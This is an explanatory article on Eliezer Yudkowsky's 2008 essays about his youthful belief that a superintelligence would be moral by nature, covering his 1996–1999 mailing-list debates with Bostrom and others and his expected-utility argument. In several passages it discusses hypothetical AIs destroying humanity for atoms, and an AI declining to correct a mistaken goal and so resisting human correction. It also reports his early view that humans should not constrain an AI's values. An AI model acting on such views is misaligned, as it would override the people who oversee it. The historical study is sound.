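# Yudkowsky's 2008 essays on his early belief that superintelligence would be good by nature

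## The essays, their author and the terms they use

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher, known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In the late 1990s, he believed instead that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it, so the best thing anyone could do was to build one quickly. He gradually gave up this belief between about 2000 and the end of 2002. In September and October 2008, he published twelve autobiographical essays about how he came to hold the belief, how he defended it and what finally led him to abandon it.

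In 1996 Yudkowsky was a self-taught teenager who wrote on transhumanist mailing lists. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. At eleven he had planned to work on nanotechnology, which means building machines and materials atom by atom. Then he came across the idea that machines might become more intelligent than people. He recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, the first of the essays, that he knew at once what he would do with the rest of his life. In *My Best and Worst Mistake* he admits that he had mostly written off academic AI as "a sick, dead field", and that he read cognitive psychology, neuroanatomy and evolutionary biology instead.

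By 2008 Yudkowsky was a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that he had helped to found. His draft chapter on cognitive biases for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* already listed that affiliation (Yudkowsky, 2006). From August 2007 to May 2009 he posted daily on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, which by his account received around a quarter of a million page views a month. He set the daily quota because he suspected it would make him write faster.

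### The twelve essays

In an earlier blog post, *My Wild and Reckless Youth*, Yudkowsky mentioned the most embarrassing mistake of his life but declined to describe it, since it would be "a long tale and complicated". He first wanted to finish a series on metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims are and what could make one true. The series ran through the summer of 2008. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he explains that he waited because he wanted readers to see clearly that his younger self had got morality wrong.

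The essays then came out over three weeks, in this order:

1. *My Childhood Death Spiral*, 15 September 2008. He learned to prize intelligence above everything else, and concluded that a machine with more of it than any human would also be more moral than any human. The title refers to an affective death spiral, his name for a feedback loop in which liking an idea makes one believe more good things of it, and so like it more.
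2. *My Best and Worst Mistake*, 16 September. He refused to define intelligence and doubted that mathematics could describe it. The refusal made him study widely, and it also let him reason loosely.
3. *Raised in Technophilia*, 17 September. He grew up suspicious of anyone who warned about new technology, until a debate over nanotechnology gave him his first doubts.
4. *A Prodigy of Refutation*, 18 September. He was good at defeating other people's ideas, and took this as a sign that his own were correct.
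5. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, 19 September. He sets out his old argument that building a superintelligence is right if anything at all is right, and the mysterious view of morality on which it rested.
6. *That Tiny Note of Discord*, 23 September. In 2000 he begins to wonder what an AI ought to do about people's wishes if life turns out to have no meaning.
7. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, 24 September. He grants in small steps that he may have been wrong, and each time finds new reasons for his old plans.
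8. *My Naturalistic Awakening*, 25 September. He arrives at the general idea of an optimization process, meaning any process that pushes the future into a small set of the outcomes that were possible, and sees what his old design would have done.
9. *The Level Above Mine*, 26 September. He writes about people whose mastery of their fields exceeds his mastery of his own.
10. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, 30 September. He decides that he has to stop, and that he does not yet know how to build an AI safely.
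11. *Beyond the Reach of God*, 4 October. He presents a thought experiment that he devised to break his own optimism, a comparison between a world in which God would step in at some point and a world that runs on physical law alone.
12. *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, 5 October. Starting from a puzzle about a mathematician's two children, he recalls the first time he called himself a Bayesian, someone who treats degrees of belief as probabilities and revises them by Bayes's theorem as evidence comes in.

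The first ten dates come from the September 2008 archive on GreaterWrong (2008), an alternative front end for Less Wrong. The eleventh comes from GreaterWrong's *Cellular automata* index, and the twelfth from a list of links under *My Naturalistic Awakening*. All the dates are in universal time, and several essays went up shortly after midnight, so for readers in California they appeared the evening before. During the four-day gaps after the fifth and ninth essays, Yudkowsky published posts on other subjects, including two about the Large Hadron Collider, and two pieces related to the ninth essay, *Competent Elites* (27 September) and *Above-Average AI Scientists* (28 September).

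When Less Wrong split off from Overcoming Bias in 2009, Yudkowsky moved his old posts there. The twelve essays later became Part X, "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age", of his ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. *Rationality Reading Group*, an April 2016 discussion post that summarizes each essay in a line or two, lists them as pages 1535 to 1601. On Less Wrong, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky, 2017) has the same twelve essays in the same order.

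The book text, which the website Read the Sequences hosts, differs slightly from the 2008 text. It uses the Singularity Institute's later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, even in passages set in 2000 and 2001. It also uses "intelligence explosion" almost throughout, where older writing on the subject usually has "the Singularity"; "Singularity" still appears once, in *That Tiny Note of Discord*.

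### Five terms

A *superintelligence* is a mind far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. A pocket calculator is not one, because it outperforms people only at arithmetic. The young Yudkowsky had no definition of the intelligence involved and did not want one, since he thought bad definitions had led AI researchers astray. In *My Best and Worst Mistake*, he writes that he was after "something powerful enough to take stars apart for raw material". By 2008 he did have a rough definition. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* describes a mind's power as its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. For example, only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a car's parts would make a vehicle a person could travel in. A random arrangement would almost certainly fail, but engineers can find one that works.

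An *intelligence explosion* is the rapid growth in ability that would follow if an AI became good enough at designing AI to improve itself. The growth would compound, roughly as savings do. At 10 per cent interest, £100 becomes £110 after one year and £121 after two, because the interest also earns interest. In an intelligence explosion the rate of growth would rise too, because each version would be a better designer than the one before and so could make a larger improvement.

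An AI's *goal system* is the part of its design that determines what it tries to bring about. In a car's navigation device, the maps and route-finding method correspond to an AI's skill, and the destination the driver enters corresponds to its goal. If someone enters the wrong town, the device will guide the driver there just as competently. An AI whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity would want is now called *misaligned*. Since about 2000, Yudkowsky has used the term *Friendly AI* for AI that its designers have made reliably benevolent.

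One way to write down goals is a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella might give a 10 to walking home dry without one and a 0 to getting soaked. Walking home dry with an umbrella might get an 8, whether or not it rains, because carrying it is a slight nuisance.

These numbers become useful when the outcome is uncertain. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

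EU(action) = p₁ × U₁ + p₂ × U₂ + …

Suppose the chance of rain is 30 per cent. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it has a utility of 8 whatever the weather, so someone who maximizes expected utility takes it. If the chance of rain is 10 per cent, leaving it at home has an expected utility of 9, so they leave it. At 20 per cent, the two choices have the same expected utility.

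The numbers have no absolute meaning. Doubling every utility in the example and adding 5 gives the outcomes 25, 21 and 5, and at a 30 per cent chance of rain, taking the umbrella still wins, by 21 to 19. Replacing U with a × U + b, for any positive a and any b, never changes a decision. The zero point is therefore a convention, like the zero on a thermometer, and a utility of 0 does not mean that an outcome is worthless. The function fixes only the order of the outcomes and the relative size of the gaps between them.

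Yudkowsky applied this vocabulary partly in hindsight. A reader of the first essay asked how Yudkowsky's 1995 self had thought intelligence was related to utility. Yudkowsky (2008) replied in the comments that his younger self would not have spent much time talking about utility, but that intelligence was a "terminal value" to him, something he valued for its own sake.

### Eliezer1997 and the other past selves

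Throughout the essays, Yudkowsky writes about his younger selves in the third person and labels each by year, from Eliezer1995 to Eliezer2002. This lets him report an old opinion without endorsing it and show one self disagreeing with another. He also finds some of his former thinking hard to reconstruct. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he tries to recall how he once overlooked the danger of human extinction, fails, and adds, "There's a reason why I refer to my past self in the third person."

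Each label stands for a set of opinions as much as for a calendar year. Eliezer2000 still agrees with Eliezer1997 about most things, and in one place Yudkowsky treats 1996 to 2000 as a single period. He doesn't claim that the years are exact. He wrote the essays without rereading his old work, which he says he cannot bear to do. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he writes of the main events, "I'm not really sure what order they happened in, let alone what year". People who had been there had already corrected him once, and a commenter under that essay remembered much of what it describes as happening about a year earlier.

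The sources also differ on the date of Yudkowsky's final change of mind. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* puts it in late 2002. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a Less Wrong wiki entry by Yudkowsky and Ruby last edited in 2020, puts it in 2003 and dates the whole story to roughly 2000 to 2003.

### Timeline, 1996 to 2008

The entries up to 2002 follow Yudkowsky's recollections in the essays, except for the publications.

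- 1996: Yudkowsky encounters the idea of an intelligence explosion and decides to devote his life to creating one.
- 1997: He works out his argument that building a superintelligence is right if anything is right.
- 1997 or 1998: While arguing about nanotechnology he notices for the first time that the survival of intelligent life from Earth is at risk. He concludes that AI must arrive before nanotechnology does.
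- 1999: He favours a large open-source project to build a self-modifying AI.
- 2000: Brian Atkins, the first funder of the Singularity Institute, is paying for its work. Yudkowsky starts to think about a fallback morality, goals to write into an AI in case it finds no objective morality to follow.
- 2001: He regards Friendly AI as a contingency plan and has dropped the open-source project, but still wants to start coding as soon as there is money. The institute publishes his *Creating Friendly AI*.
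- 2002: He writes "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a chapter that draws on the evolution of the human mind. Late in the year (2003 in the wiki entry) he realizes that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity, and decides that he is not ready to build an AI.
- 2004: The institute publishes his *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for what a Friendly AI should aim at.
- August 2006: He completes a draft of his chapter on cognitive biases for *Global Catastrophic Risks*.
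- 2007: "Levels of Organization" appears in print, in the volume *Artificial General Intelligence*. In August he begins to post daily on Overcoming Bias.
- Summer 2008: He posts the series on metaethics.
- 15 September to 5 October 2008: He publishes the twelve essays.

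## The belief that greater intelligence brings better morals

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky recalls concluding when he was younger that "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality". This slogan combines three claims.

- Knowledge: a superintelligence would know what is right.
- Motivation: it would want to do what is right.
- Benefit: its doing what is right would be good for human beings.

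Anyone who wants a superintelligence for humanity's sake needs three claims to be true: that it would know what is right, that it would do what is right, and that humanity would benefit as a result. The first does not guarantee the second, since a judge can know that taking bribes is wrong and still take them. The first two together do not guarantee the third, since a judge who rightly sends a thief to prison leaves the thief worse off. Yudkowsky accepted all three claims in 1996. By the autumn of 1998 he had given up the third, but he still wanted a superintelligence as much as ever.

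### What Yudkowsky believed in 1996 and in 1998

The change shows in Yudkowsky's messages to Extropians, a mailing list for transhumanists. He called superintelligent beings Powers, a term from Vernor Vinge's science fiction. On 22 November 1996 he wrote that the Powers "will be ethical", because they would deduce the Meaning of Life and build their motivations on it. He wrote that if human life had any true meaning, they would know it instantly, and would upgrade us and upload our minds to run on computers. He distinguished "ethical" from "moral". He saw morality as a set of evolved instincts, including self-righteousness, and thought any Power would erase such instincts once it saw how absurd they were.

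Damien Sullivan, who posted as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), asked why the Meaning of Life should be the same for every observer. "My meaning of a chicken's life is to feed me," he wrote. A Power might look at people in the same way. Yudkowsky answered on 3 December 1996 with an argument about how goals work:

1. Most goals serve other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch.
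2. It pays to check whether a goal has a justification. With a tissue already in reach, there is no reason to cross the room.
3. In human beings the chain of justifications ends in goals that came from evolution or upbringing and have no justification of their own.
4. A mind that questions all its goals will form the idea of a goal that justifies itself. This would be the Meaning of Life. Like a First Cause it would depend on nothing else, and so not on who is asking.
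5. If such a goal can override the goals built into a Power, the Power will be ethical.

Step 4 shows at most that a very intelligent mind would look for a self-justifying goal, not that one exists. Step 5 is conditional, and Yudkowsky gives no reason in the message to think the condition holds. The benefit claim had even less support. He wrote that he believed our lives have meaning, that this was "not all faith", and that he had not published the rest. He also wrote that if our lives had no objective meaning then, ethically speaking, he did not care whether the Powers ground us up for spare atoms.

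In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, posted on 7 September, Yudkowsky (1998) was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this "precludes taking us apart for spare atoms". He thought they might do so simply for efficiency, even if we posed no threat. He now found his earlier picture "suspiciously malleable to my own desires", since in it he survived and became a Power. But he wrote that his dedication to the Singularity stayed much the same while the probabilities of the various outcomes moved anywhere between 0 and 90 per cent. By then his support rested on a separate argument from expected utility, that building a superintelligence is right if anything is right.

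In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that humanity's fate depended on whether superintelligences would need our atoms, whether they would value us, and, if they did, whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed our atoms and did not value us, we would die. If they valued us and did not use force, we would live in a simulated world until we grew up. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question, and they changed from month to month. He admitted that when he had promised ethical Powers, he "hadn't the faintest idea" what the word meant.

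Hal Finney, another member of the list, pointed out that there are probably infinitely many possible moral systems and asked how anyone could single out the absolute one. On 4 December 1998 Yudkowsky replied that the only honest answer to whether an absolute one exists was "I don't know". His position in late 1998 was therefore that a superintelligence would find the moral truth and act on it, if there is one, and that nobody could say whether humanity would survive that.

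### The exchange with Nick Bostrom

Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), was then a philosopher at the London School of Economics. He too hoped that people would eventually build superintelligence, but he wanted them to work out what could go wrong first. Yudkowsky had assumed that nobody knows what the objective morality is. Bostrom (1998) objected on 4 December that people already know parts of it. He wrote that probably everyone on the list knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. He also argued that if it is morally better for people now alive to survive, and a year's delay would greatly improve their chances, then the right thing to do is to wait a year.

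Yudkowsky replied the same day that he did not know torture was wrong, only that there was at least a 90 per cent probability that it was not right, though he would still cheerfully shoot the torturer. He feared that human morality might be mistaken, as the belief in a flat Earth had been. Two days earlier he had told another member, Paul Hughes, that choosing the wrong goal is like having a hallucination, and that once a superintelligence existed, "I've handed over the responsibility". He now likewise advised Bostrom to leave moral obligations to the superintelligences, which would see for themselves if saving the living was objectively right. It would be "a REAL problem" if they did not follow morality, he wrote, but he saw no way to find out without trying it.

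That is a large concession because his whole plan depended on the motivation claim, and the only test he could think of was to build a superintelligence, which nobody could undo if the claim proved false.

In his next message, which Yudkowsky (1998) quoted and answered on 6 December, Bostrom attacked this claim. He wrote that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and that he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but argued that whether it acts on this depends on how much weight it gives to moral considerations. He concluded that we should build strong moral drives into superintelligences and link them to a moral system that places great value on human survival.

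Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He said programmers should make the AI seek correct answers rather than give it a particular set of them. Bostrom had added that, moral or not, we would want to make sure that superintelligences are kind to us and let us upload. Yudkowsky answered that we would not want to, because ensuring this would be immoral. He compared it to torturing little children to death, "but with a much higher certainty of evil".

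The comparison makes sense only if "good" means whatever the objective morality turns out to require, whether or not that includes us. Yudkowsky (1998) had made the same point two days earlier to Alejandro Dubrovsky, who doubted that anyone could know whether finding the meaning of life would be a good thing. Yudkowsky replied that there was no way of knowing whether life is good or bad, but that it was "unqualifiedly good" that a superintelligence should find out and act accordingly. On this view, a designer who steers the outcome towards human survival interferes with the only inquiry that could establish whether it matters.

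On 7 December Bostrom (1998) clarified that he had granted less than Yudkowsky's knowledge claim. He meant that a superintelligence could work out whatever moral system our words already express and how we intended it to apply to particular cases, which requires no objective morality. He thought the designers then had to define a moral system that valued our survival and our gradual development into something more than human, and give the AI a strong desire to live by it. He answered the charge of immorality by arguing that even if it were slightly immoral to put a premium on our survival, we should do it simply because we want to survive. He would not vote for a policy of engineering "our own martyrdom", and he argued that the universe has enough resources to keep a few inefficient humans.

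Bostrom also offered an argument that did not depend on wanting to survive. Human life may have great moral value, and protecting people would be an easy way to insure against a selfish superintelligence destroying it. This argument seems attractive for someone as unsure about the value of human life as Yudkowsky was. But he could reply that if human life is valuable, a superintelligence will know that and spare us, so no insurance is needed. That reply works only if the motivation claim is true, so anyone who sees even a modest chance that the claim is false has a reason to accept Bostrom's proposal.

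Dan Fabulich (1998), who wrote to the list within hours of Yudkowsky's answer on 6 December, doubted both the knowledge claim and the motivation claim. He argued that a superintelligence would start out with its own way of judging things. If it adopted rules for revising its rules, it would judge those by its own standards too, and they might lead it away from the correct morality, if there was one. He doubted that there was. He asked why it wouldn't simply pursue its own interests, in the broad sense in which Mother Teresa pursued hers. This objection applies directly to the 1996 argument, because a mind that questions all its goals still needs some standard for deciding which to keep.

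### The odds he gave

On 4 December 1998, Yudkowsky wrote to Hughes that he was 98 per cent sure that the Singularity was a good thing, but only 40 per cent sure that human awareness was. Both figures assumed that meaning and reality exist. Without that assumption, he rated his reasoning at about 92 per cent. He put the chance of a Singularity happening at all between 30 and 80 per cent.

The first two numbers have a consequence he did not spell out. If A is "the Singularity is good" and B is "human awareness is not good", then

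P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1 = 0.98 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.58.

His own figures therefore made it more likely than not that the Singularity was good and human awareness was not. In the same message he denied ever having proposed to exterminate humanity himself. He was willing to accept a superintelligence's opinion on the matter, "even if I knew it would result in our death".

In his message to Bostrom two days later, Yudkowsky gave a 1 per cent chance that values imposed on an AI could get us into "paradise" in a case where the alternative was extermination. This was not an estimate of humanity's chances of survival. The figure also depended on people prohibiting the enhancement of human intelligence. If they instead imposed the same values on enhanced humans, the chance would fall by a factor of 100, to one in ten thousand. He did not show how he reached any of these figures, so they are evidence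 of little more than how confident he felt.

### The case against built-in values

By the time he answered Bostrom, Yudkowsky had been arguing against built-in values for months. On 7 September 1998 he announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, an about half-complete design document. The announcement lists a section called "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws". Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey three laws, which require them to avoid harming people, follow orders and protect themselves. Yudkowsky's rule for programmers was "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI." On 11 September he complained that Asimov had taught everyone to think that AIs need such laws to keep them in order. He thought the laws would drive robots insane, and he worried that readers of stories about insane robots would conclude that the robots needed more laws.

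The writer Damien Broderick thought the directive silly, and asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary or illogical. The next day Yudkowsky offered a new wording that began "No damn coercions and no damn lies". In it, he told programmers to triple-check the reasoning behind the AI's goals, make sure the AI knew it was fallible, and otherwise let it make up its own mind. A coercion was any goal that the AI could not have thought up by pure logic.

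Michael Lorrey (1998) suggested telling an AI to choose whatever best served its own long-term rational self-interest, because he believed that the choices that benefit oneself most also harm others least. Yudkowsky rejected this on 14 September, saying that there should be no basic rules at all, "not even to serve the truth". Later that day he explained that he was speaking as a programmer and not as a moral philosopher. He worried most about the highest altruistic motives, because people who felt sure that they ought to do something would not stop to ask whether it would work.

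One of Yudkowsky's three reasons for expecting built-in values to fail concerned definitions. If programmers told an AI to keep humans alive and gave it a rigid definition of "human", the AI might forbid uploading because an uploaded mind didn't fit the definition. It might also forbid people to change enough to escape boredom, because they would no longer count as human, and they would go on living for trillions of years, screaming. Yudkowsky told Bostrom that he would prefer a quick death. Bostrom thought the risk slim and proposed a clause that would let humans or their descendants overrule the AI's other laws by democratic decision. The clause would deal with this case, since people could vote to allow uploading. But the programmers would still have to define "descendant" and "decision", and they could get those definitions wrong too.

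Yudkowsky also argued that an AI that repeatedly redesigns itself will either correct its makers' mistakes or compound them. If it corrects them, it will make the right moral choices. If it compounds them, what the makers intended will not survive, and we will end up among "twisted, insane genies" or in a hell that nobody can imagine. Built-in values would do no good in either case. This argument leaves out the possibility Bostrom was hoping for, that a goal stays roughly as the programmers wrote it. It also counts against Yudkowsky's own plan, because programmers can make mistakes in a method for finding moral truth as well. Yudkowsky answered "I hope not" when Bostrom said that superintelligences might not be moral if we built them in the wrong way.

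The remaining reason, in *Singularity Analysis*, was that "questions of morality are questions of truth" and that truths are more stable than lies in a mind that keeps changing. An AI that loses a justified goal in a redesign can derive it again, but it cannot recover an arbitrary one. If each redesign carries a 5 per cent risk of losing an arbitrary goal, the chance that the goal survives fifty redesigns is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. Yudkowsky was 85 per cent sure that, at least for AIs that humans could design, there is a point beyond which the logical goals are certain to win. He was nearly certain that they would win even if losing remained possible.

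In *Comparative AI disasters*, written in February 1999, Yudkowsky tried to show how this would happen by imagining two almost identical AIs (Yudkowsky, 1999). Bostrom's AI begins with the goal of maximizing joy and has no reasons for it, while Yudkowsky's pursues pleasure because it reasons that pleasure is probably good. At first they make practically the same choices. Then each AI redesigns its goal system. Yudkowsky's AI can restate its chain of reasoning in the new format. Bostrom's has no reasons to restate, so it may treat its goal as a by-product of bad design and leave it out, and after that "Lord knows" what it will do. Yudkowsky conceded that if either designer had done his job properly, the AI would have urgently asked for advice before changing its goals. He also admitted that he had been "flat wrong" a week earlier about whether an AI would keep a separate goal system.

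All this assumes that an AI would be indifferent to its own goal. But an AI that wants to maximize joy has reason to copy that goal carefully into its next version, because a version without it would produce less joy. Yudkowsky came close to saying so himself a month later, in a message of 25 March 1999. He quoted a draft precaution under which an AI would have a human check any change to its goal system, since a small error can amplify itself "because you won't want to change it back". If an AI does not want to correct a wrong goal, arbitrary goals can last.

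The word "coercion" obscured a similar difficulty, because it suggests that programmers would be forcing an AI to act against what it really wants. Bostrom denied that he was proposing this. On 8 December 1998 he wrote that the trick is to choose the values of superintelligences so that they would not want to hurt us: "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police." In a message that Brown (1998) quoted the next day, a member who called himself Samael stated the underlying point, that an AI will not want anything unless somebody gives it a goal or it acquires one through sloppy programming. Billy Brown replied that Yudkowsky's AI would be able to create its own goals from its understanding of the world.

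Brown opposed built-in values without sharing Yudkowsky's optimism. In another message that day, Brown (1998) asked the list to trust programmers on programming questions. He argued that programmers could not write even a simple static program without bugs, and that a self-modifying AI would have at least hundreds of thousands of lines of code. A fixed morality module would eventually break, and one that changed with the AI would mutate unpredictably. He thought the best anyone could do was teach the AI to deduce its own rules and hope that they required it to be nice to fellow sentients. Robin Hanson (1998) thought that people could do a little more. They could create many AIs, watch how these treated each other in contained environments, and release only those whose behaviour seemed stably moral. He expected evolutionary pressure to act on the AIs again after their release, so they would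 stay moral only if the world rewarded it.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky returned to the question at the end of February 1999. Bostrom suggested giving a superintelligence the desire to interpret all its values as its human creators had intended. Yudkowsky answered that those values would still have to last into and beyond the superhuman stage, and that arbitrary values would not last that long.

In the argument about definitions, Yudkowsky had described a machine that does exactly what its makers specified and gives them something they never wanted. In 1998 he took this as a reason to specify nothing. In 2001, his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features an AI would need to be benevolent. He still thought that a badly specified value could ruin everything, but because he no longer trusted a superintelligence to find the right values unaided, he now took this as a reason to specify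 them with great care.

### The chimpanzee and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The 2008 essay gives a simpler intuition behind the belief. When someone told the young Yudkowsky that goodness depends on wisdom and has nothing to do with intelligence, it sounded to him like his parents' put-downs. He had used his intelligence to build his own code of ethics. He thought any fool could see that intelligence has a great deal to do with morality: "just try explaining the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee".

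In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police hold two partners in crime in separate cells. Each serves one year if both stay silent and two years if both betray each other. If only one betrays, the traitor goes free and the other serves three years. Each prisoner serves a year less by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, each serves a year more than if both had stayed silent. Many moral rules, such as keeping promises and paying one's share, help people out of situations like this one, and a creature must be able to follow this reasoning to understand what the rules are for.

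Some of morality does need intelligence, but it does not follow that more intelligence brings more morality. Plants need water, but too much kills them. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that morality requires a minimum of intelligence. It is equally compatible with the view that intelligence beyond the minimum makes no moral difference and the view that it makes a mind better at getting whatever it already wants, good or bad. The second view fits well with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

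The Prisoner's Dilemma also supports the opposite view. Someone who fully understands it sees that mutual silence is better for both, but also that each does better by betraying the other. People often cooperate anyway because they will meet again, because others will hear of it, or because they care about their partner. The first two reasons depend on the partner being able to retaliate. Yudkowsky made a similar point in March 1999, when he wrote that humans evolved personal integrity only because they are fallible, have different goals and can hurt one another, and that keeping one's word on "mere principle" would probably not guide a Power. In December 1998 he had told Bostrom that any being "short of superintelligence" is still bound by game theory. A superintelligence with nothing to fear from us would lack the usual reasons to cooperate, even if it understood the Prisoner's Dilemma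 better than we do. Lorrey's proposal has the same weakness, since harming others is bad for business only when they can retaliate.

The question is whether intelligence above the human level brings better morals, and the list had only human beings and fiction to go on. Bostrom's clever villains are evidence against a strict link between intelligence and goodness, though all human beings lie within a narrow range of intelligence. Hughes (1998) brought up the Borg, the *Star Trek* species that absorbs other species by force. The Borg are far ahead of us technologically, and their ethics contradict ours completely. They show that one can describe an advanced and ruthless species without contradiction, but they prove nothing about real minds. In support of the belief, *Singularity Analysis* pointed to a long tradition of slightly more intelligent people who replace the goals evolution gave them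 with their own. That is some evidence that intelligence weakens the influence of instinct. It does not show that the new goals are better, since a man who gives up having children to conquer his neighbours has also replaced his evolved goals.

J. Storrs Hall defended a version of the belief in *Beyond AI* (2007), well after Yudkowsky had dropped his. Hall suggests that people have become better because they have become smarter, and that AIs will likewise evolve "unselfish genes" and a "hyperhuman morality". Even if he is right about the past, people also acquired courts, wealth and trading partners, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from intelligence. They also kept the same basic emotions, including sympathy, and an AI would have these only if someone built them in or some other process produced them.

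## The argument that building superintelligence is right if anything is right

Yudkowsky still wanted a superintelligence after he had stopped promising that it would be good for people, because he had an argument for building one that was supposed to hold whatever the meaning of life turned out to be, and even if life had none. He gives it in the voice of his 1997 self in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. In steps, it goes like this:

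1. Nobody knows whether life has a meaning.
2. If life has no meaning, every outcome has a utility of zero.
3. A possibility in which all outcomes have the same utility cannot affect which action has the highest expected utility.
4. So we can always act as if life has a meaning, even without knowing what it is.
5. Before anyone can act on the meaning of life, someone has to find out what it is.
6. People are still arguing about it, so the problem is probably too hard for them.
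7. A superintelligence could solve it.
8. Once it had the answer, a superintelligence would act on it.
9. So building a superintelligence is right, if anything is right.

The essay only implies step 5, and the young Yudkowsky left out step 8. In 2008 he named the assumption behind step 8, which he "did not even think to explicitly note" when he was younger. He had assumed both that some chain of reasoning would compel any mind to act and that whatever compels minds this way is what people mean by "right", though either could be false without the other.

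He also had an answer for anyone who warned that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He thought such a person must believe either that wiping out humanity is right or that nothing is right. If it is right, there is nothing to object to. If nothing is right, it cannot be right to refrain from building a superintelligence, so the warning gives no reason to refrain. But a superintelligence might also wipe out humanity and be wrong to do so. Only step 8 rules that out, so his answer depends on a premise he had not stated.

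The young Yudkowsky had a theory about why the problem is too hard for people. Philosophers often object that nobody can derive an "ought" from pure logic, because an "ought" only ever follows from another "ought". He noticed that the same reasoning would "prove" that nothing exists, because a cause only ever comes from another cause, and a real thing from another real thing. He concluded that conscious experience, existence and morality are three hard problems, and that they are probably linked, since the feeling of pleasure is one of the best candidates for something desirable in itself. Philosophers had failed to solve them in 2,500 years, and he thought they were too simple to have complicated solutions, so he inferred that the answers lay outside the concepts humans can form. He thought consciousness might even require new physics.

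The comparison with existence is weaker than it looks, because we know that things exist, so the proof that nothing exists must have gone wrong somewhere. We don't independently know that there are objective "oughts", as Yudkowsky admits in step 1. The 2,500 years of failure could mean that the question is too hard for us, that it has no answer, or that it is confused. His calculation allowed him to disregard the second possibility, and he did not consider the third.

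### What he wrote at the time

Yudkowsky reconstructed the argument from memory in 2008, but his writings from 1998 and 1999 confirm the main steps. They also show that he meant to give the same argument to the AI, which the essay does not mention.

For readers without a technical background, Yudkowsky (1999) began *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* with humanity's place in the cosmos. A blog called Robotory reposted this opening in September 2002. He writes that our role is "to become or create our successors", and that some technology will take us beyond the human condition, almost certainly within the reader's lifetime, unless we destroy ourselves first. He estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, a hundred million times as many as a home computer. IBM had announced a machine for 2005 that would come within a factor of a hundred of that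 speed. He leaves the purpose of existence open, writing that "Whatever the ultimate ends of existence, we might live to see them."

This opening reaches the same conclusion as the argument in the 2008 essay, but without any calculation about meaning. It also argues that superintelligence is feasible, which the essay takes for granted. In January 2002 Yudkowsky still recommended the FAQ to someone who had asked about the purpose of life, though he called it a bit obsolete in light of *Creating Friendly AI*. He later wrote on his website that everything he had written in 2002 or earlier was "completely obsolete".

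The calculation does appear in *Singularity Analysis*, where Yudkowsky gave a "moderate probability" to life being meaningless. He did not worry about this, because "it cancels out of distribution-of-effort calculations". He expected a superintelligence to stop doing anything if it became certain that all goals have zero value.

On 24 February 1999, Yudkowsky wrote the argument out for Bostrom as instructions for an AI that starts with no goals at all:

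- The AI considers a proposition P, that at least one goal has a value other than zero. It gives P an unknown probability.
- If P is false, all choices are equally good, so that branch cancels out.
- The AI can therefore act as if P were true. Yudkowsky stressed that it does not assume P.
- It now has a goal, G, about which it knows only that its value is not zero.

Even an unknown goal can guide action. Thinking about a goal usually helps one to achieve it, so the AI already has a reason to think about G. Even if G turned out to be something to avoid, it would help to know that. In *Comparative AI disasters*, written two days later, Yudkowsky described the next step his design normally took. It tied the value of G to the fact that a superintelligence would be more useful for pursuing G than the intelligence available now. An AI with no goals would thus adopt the goal of becoming more intelligent.

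He called this the Interim Goal System, because the AI was to use it only until it discovered the real goal. In *Singularity Analysis* he described his own outlook as "the Interim Goal System for humans". He was following the same reasoning he intended to build into the AI, so the AI would have had difficulty noticing a mistake in it.

### The calculation

Let p be the probability that life has a meaning. If it has one, let B be the utility of building a superintelligence and N the utility of not building one. If life has no meaning, both choices have the same utility, c. Then:

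EU(build) = p × B + (1 − p) × c

EU(not build) = p × N + (1 − p) × c

Subtracting one from the other leaves

EU(build) − EU(not build) = p × (B − N)

Yudkowsky gave no utilities for this argument, so the numbers in the following examples are invented. Suppose B is 50, N is 10 and c is 0. If p is 0.5, building has an expected utility of 25 and not building has 5, a difference of 20. If p is 0.01, the difference shrinks to 0.4, but building is still better, as it is for any p above zero. This is why Yudkowsky thought he could be almost certain that life is meaningless and still know what to do.

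The algebra is correct. The argument fails because the real choice does not have the simple structure that the algebra assumes.

### Where it fails

In 2008 Yudkowsky pointed out that the calculation also works if a meaningless life has a utility of 100. With c = 100 and p = 0.5, the two expected utilities in the example become 75 and 55, and the difference is still 20. By the same reasoning, the possibility that everything is equally wonderful would also drop out of the calculation. The zero point of a utility function is only a convention, so a world where everything is worthless and one where everything is equally precious have equivalent utility functions. His younger self had thought of utility as "a sort of stuff" that outcomes contain, and of a meaningless life as one with none of it left.

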